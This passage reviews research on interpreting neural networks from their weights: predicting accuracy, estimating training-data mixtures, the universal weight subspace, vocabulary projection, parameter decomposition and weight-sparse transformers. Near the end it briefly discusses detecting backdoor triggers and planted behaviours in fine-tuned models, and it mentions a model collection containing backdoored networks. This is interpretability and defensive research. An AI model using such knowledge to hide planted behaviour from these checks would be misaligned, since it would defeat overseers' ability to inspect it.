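In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues trained 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four sets of pictures. According to Han and colleagues in their survey, all the classifiers had the same three-layer design, while the learning rate, optimizer, starting values and other settings varied. Unterthiner and colleagues then predicted each classifier's accuracy from statistics of its weights, without running it. Kabra and colleagues report that these predictions had an R² of at least 0.98, where

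R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here y is a classifier's measured accuracy, ŷ is its predicted accuracy, and ȳ is the average measured accuracy. Perfect predictions give a score of 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0.

A high R² is easier to reach when accuracies vary widely. Suppose half of the networks fail to train and score about 10%, while the others score about 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each half. A program that only recognizes failed training would predict 10% or 90%. Its average squared error would be 25, compared with a total variance of 1,625, so its R² would be 0.985. Unterthiner and colleagues' predictor may have done more than recognize failed training, but its R² doesn't establish this.

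Even a perfect prediction of accuracy reveals little about what a network has learned. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024) write in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse* that the predictors also worked on architectures and datasets they hadn't been trained on. A program that learns from classifiers of clothing and then works on classifiers of house numbers must be using general signs of successful training, not anything specific to shirts or digits. Kabra and colleagues similarly call predicting a single number substantially weaker than describing what a network has learned.

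Eilertsen and colleagues studied a second collection from 2020, of 13,000 image classifiers with varied designs. To compare networks of different sizes, they listed each network's weights from the first layer to the last, cut the list into 32 equal stretches, and counted how many weights in each stretch fell into each of 32 ranges. Reordering the neurons changes these 1,024 counts little, because most of the reordering happens within a stretch. Linear classifiers used the counts to predict a network's dataset, batch size, optimizer, activation function and type of starting values. Overall, these classifiers did much better than ones given a shortened list of the raw weights.

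A two-dimensional map of the collection had distinct clusters, but they mostly reflected how the researchers had trained the networks. The largest cluster they examined had 1,079 networks whose weights had started at a constant value. Their accuracy averaged 10.8% on a scale from the worst network on each dataset (0%) to the best (100%). Another cluster had 265 networks and averaged 91.9%, and most of its networks used the same activation function and one of two optimizers. Colouring the map by accuracy would show clear regions of good and bad networks, but not what any of them recognizes.

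One cluster contained two networks trained on the same handwritten digits, one with 99.0% accuracy and the other with 19.6%. Eilertsen and colleagues take this as a sign that good and bad solutions can be close together in weight space. But their summary doesn't record where each weight is within its stretch. Shuffling the weights inside every stretch would ruin a network but leave all 1,024 numbers unchanged, so two networks with the same summary can be far apart in weight space.

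### Training data and larger collections

*WARP* comes closer to reading content from whole networks. It estimates what share of a language model's training text came from each of several domains, using only the weights. In controlled experiments on two older models, the average error was as low as 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, or 4.6 and 10.4 percentage points per domain if the shares add up to 1. WARP did better than membership inference, which tests whether a model has seen particular texts.

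Whether an error of 10.4 points is good depends on the mixtures. Suppose five domains supplied 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the text. Guessing 20% for each would be off by 12 points on average. Guessing equal shares would do better if there were more domains or the true shares were more even. The error for BERT is more convincing, but even a precise estimate of the mixture is much coarser than naming a fact the model learned.

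Progress on larger networks is hard to judge because the standard collections of networks, called model zoos, are mostly small or too uniform. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticizes a widely available collection of ResNet-18 image classifiers because the classifiers differ only in their random seed. A program that predicts their accuracy therefore has to predict the effects of chance in training. The paper adds four collections, including one of networks with hidden backdoors and one of vision transformers with up to 86 million weights, about a hundredth as many as in an 8-billion-weight language model.

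Han and colleagues' survey includes a collection of 240 fine-tuned transformers made from only ten pretrained networks, each fine-tuned in 24 ways on the same pictures. Splitting these models at random into training and test sets would create the same problem with near-copies as in the face collection, because a probe could do well on some questions by identifying which pretrained network a model came from.

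Many earlier methods also required all the networks to have the same architecture, a restriction that *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* set out to remove. In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) trained on the varied models that people upload instead of a purpose-built collection. They report that their program could then handle models for kinds of data it hadn't encountered. Using public models matters in practice because training thousands of large language models from scratch for a benchmark is impractical. As *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out, building the collections and training the programs that read them also takes computation, which offsets some of the computation saved by not running the models.

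Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have validated methods of this kind mostly on small and medium-sized networks. Work on transformers and image generators typically covers only part of the weights or uses models that haven't finished training.

### The universal subspace

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture learn weights that lie mostly in the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of task, data and starting values. They examined more than 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers, 177 GPT-2 models and 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B.

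Kaushik and colleagues report that 16 or fewer directions per layer hold most of the information in the Mistral adapters. This isn't directly comparable with Grävinghoff and colleagues' result for face adapters, where even 256 components held less than half of the variance, because the two analyses define a data point differently. Grävinghoff and colleagues treated each adapter as one point. Kaushik and colleagues, in the simplest version of their method, treat each column of a weight matrix as a point, pool the columns from all the models, and apply PCA to the pool. A fuller version also does this for the rows.

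Suppose one model has a matrix with the columns (1, 2) and (3, 6), and another has a matrix with the columns (−2, −4) and (−2, −4). All four columns lie on the line through the origin and (1, 2), so a single shared direction accounts for 100% of the variance. The models differ only in their columns' positions along that line, which are 1 and 3 in the first model and −2 and −2 in the second. A list of shared directions omits these positions, so it can't be used to tell the models apart.

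To test whether the shared directions are sufficient, the researchers rebuilt models from them and measured accuracy again:

| Models | Original accuracy | Rebuilt accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, familiar tasks | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Vision transformers, five models outside the collection | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Five ResNet-50 image classifiers | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50s trained from scratch, unfamiliar tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

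The vision transformers used 16 directions per layer. One of the five ResNet-50s lost much more than the average, falling from 93.5% to 83.8% on pictures of pets. The researchers also rebuilt the Mistral adapters from the directions they had left out, and performance was drastically worse, so the leading directions matter for what those adapters do.

Such directions can appear for several reasons other than shared meaning, including a shared base model. The method subtracts the models' average weights before the analysis and adds them back when rebuilding a network. If most of the vision transformers are fine-tuned copies of a few popular models, the average will resemble those models, and a rebuilt network may work well mainly because it is close to its parent. Comparing the rebuilt networks with the average alone would show how much the 16 directions add.

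Training itself is another possible cause. If a layer computes h = Wx, the gradient of the error with respect to W for one example is δxᵀ, where δ lists how the error changes with each output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of the input x, so with plain gradient descent, each row of a weight update is a combination of the inputs the layer received in training. For example, if the third entry of x is always zero, no training task can change the third column of W. Models fine-tuned from the same base have similar kinds of activations at each layer, so their updates can share input directions even if they learn unrelated tasks.

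The starting values could have the same effect on adapters. If 500 rank-16 adapters start from the same random A, they share 16 directions before training. Repeating the analysis on adapters initialized with different seeds would show how much of this overlap remains.

The ResNet-50s trained from scratch have no common base model, so they are the best evidence against these explanations. The result is also surprising, because networks trained separately normally have their neurons in unrelated orders. It depends on how many directions the researchers kept, since any network can be rebuilt from enough of them. A simple control would shuffle each network's neurons at random and repeat the analysis. If the same number of directions still rebuilt the networks equally well, the result wouldn't depend on corresponding neurons having learned similar things.

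Kaushik and colleagues also give a theorem that assumes tasks come at random from one population and bounds the error in estimating that population's main directions. It doesn't establish that a small shared subspace exists. Part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks halves it. The rest depends on how well each model learned its task. The whole bound is inversely proportional to the gap between the last direction kept and the next one. The theorem is about functions, and it carries over to weights most directly when models share a base and behave almost linearly near it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is only partly linear.

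The directions can be useful for training. For a new image task, the researchers froze them and trained only about 10,000 coefficients, compared with 86 million weights in ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this method reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of flower images, it reached 90.1% compared with 98.8%, which is about eight times as many errors. Training the same number of coefficients along random directions would show how much of this accuracy depends on the universal directions.

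None of these experiments shows what any direction in weight space means. Kaushik and colleagues don't identify a direction that corresponds to flowers or a writing style, and they don't move a model along a direction to see what changes. *Position*, a paper on generating weights with AI, also argues that high-performing models occupy low-dimensional, highly structured regions of weight space. Such structure makes weights easier to compress, but not necessarily easier to understand.

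### Turning weights into words

A researcher can use a language model's vocabulary to interpret a direction without comparing many models. As with a single adapter, the network's final matrix can be used to find which tokens the direction promotes. The direction can be a piece of any matrix that writes to the residual stream. Suppose an output direction is (1, 0.5), and the vectors for "tea", "kettle" and "tax" are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each vector by the direction entry by entry and adding the results gives scores of 2.5, 2 and −0.5, which suggests that the direction promotes words about tea.

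In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Guy Dar and colleagues extended this idea to all the weights of a transformer, including those that read from the stream. They used it to match the weights of different models that share a vocabulary. They also produced a working classifier without further training by translating the weights of a fine-tuned classifier into those of another model that had only been pretrained. The shared vocabulary gave the two networks common coordinates, which adapters get from a shared base model.

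Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied the same projection to singular vectors in a 2022 post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*. In GPT-2 models, many directions in the feedforward and attention matrices each produced a list of words on one theme. Deleting a direction changed the scores of words on its theme more than the scores of other words. This is stronger evidence than the word lists alone, because it tests a reading of the weights by changing them.

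Later layers may transform a direction, but its list of top words can also mislead for other reasons. People are good at finding a theme in ten words, so a fair test would mix in lists from random directions and have readers judge them all without knowing which are random. Singular vectors of one matrix are at right angles to each other, so two related concepts whose directions aren't at right angles can be blended. There may also be no word for what a direction does, for example if it tracks the depth of nested brackets.

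### Splitting a network into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that correspond to steps in the computation rather than to words. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a version of it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write all of a network's weights as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …,

where each P can include weights from several layers. A training procedure adjusts the pieces to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, only a few of them should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

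This resembles the split into plants, animals and fungi imagined on LessWrong, except that the method has to find the parts itself. In small networks that the researchers designed with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms, including some spread over more than one layer.

Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues made the method more stable in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split each matrix into rank-1 pieces and trained a second program to predict which pieces matter for a given input. They then removed random amounts of the pieces predicted not to matter and checked that the output stayed the same. Testing many random combinations makes it harder for a piece to seem unimportant only because another piece compensates for its removal.

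The method worked on somewhat larger networks than before, but these were still far smaller than a practical language model. It also requires running the network on many inputs to learn which pieces it needs for each input. The resulting description of the weights therefore doesn't come from the weights alone, which fits Olah's view that weights make sense only together with activations.

### Training networks to be readable

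In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided part of the difficulty by training small language models on computer code with most of the weights forced to be exactly zero. A neuron in a layer with 1,000 inputs ordinarily has 1,000 incoming connections to consider, but only one on average if 99.9% of the weights are zero.

For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do the task. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In what remained, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. On average, the parts needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text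 equally well.

This is evidence for the strongest of the four claims, that weights can explain how a model computes its output, at least for simple tasks in specially trained models. The sparse models were much easier to follow than the ordinary ones, though both did the same tasks and were about equally good at predicting text. Some of the difficulty of reading weights must therefore come from how ordinary training arranges knowledge among them, not only from what they have learned.

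The method doesn't make an existing model readable, although Gao and colleagues report preliminary attempts to link sparse models to ordinary ones. To match an ordinary model's ability, a sparse model must be larger and takes much more computation to train. The researchers say that scaling sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable is an unsolved problem.

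### Which adapter results carry over

Most of the results on adapters do not depend on LoRA. If the base model is known, researchers can also add, scale or decompose the update from full fine-tuning. Task arithmetic worked with full updates, and Zhong and Raghunathan's alarm detected triggers in fully fine-tuned models as well as in adapters. Full updates also avoid factor ambiguity, because they are not split into factors B and A.

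Small, unrelated changes to millions of weights can hide a meaningful one. For example, if training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the noise has a total length of about 0.41. A meaningful rank-1 piece with strength 0.05 would then make up only about 1.5% of the update's squared length, so two models that share only this piece would have a cosine similarity of about 0.015. But the largest singular value of the noise is only about 0.0001 × (64 + 64), or 0.013, so the meaningful piece would stand out in a singular value decomposition. Real training noise is less regular, but the example suggests that moving to full fine-tuning may weaken maps based on distance more than methods based on singular vectors.

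A shared base model matters more than low rank, because without one the glasses direction would change the wrong weights. Matching neurons or using a common vocabulary may recover some of the correspondence between networks, but nobody has shown that an attribute edit like those of Dravid and colleagues works across separately trained image generators.

Results from narrow training are the least likely to carry over to pretrained networks. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces of planted behaviours, and pretraining uses far more varied text, drawn from a large part of the internet.

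Labels also mean different things for adapters and base models. A face adapter draws one person, so "wears glasses" can be a property of the whole adapter. The base model draws people with or without glasses depending on the prompt, so it has no single position along the glasses direction that could be right or wrong. The useful questions about a general-purpose network are about how it behaves under different conditions, such as when it draws glasses, which instructions it refuses, and what would make it lie. A single score per network can't answer these questions, even if a probe predicts that score accurately.
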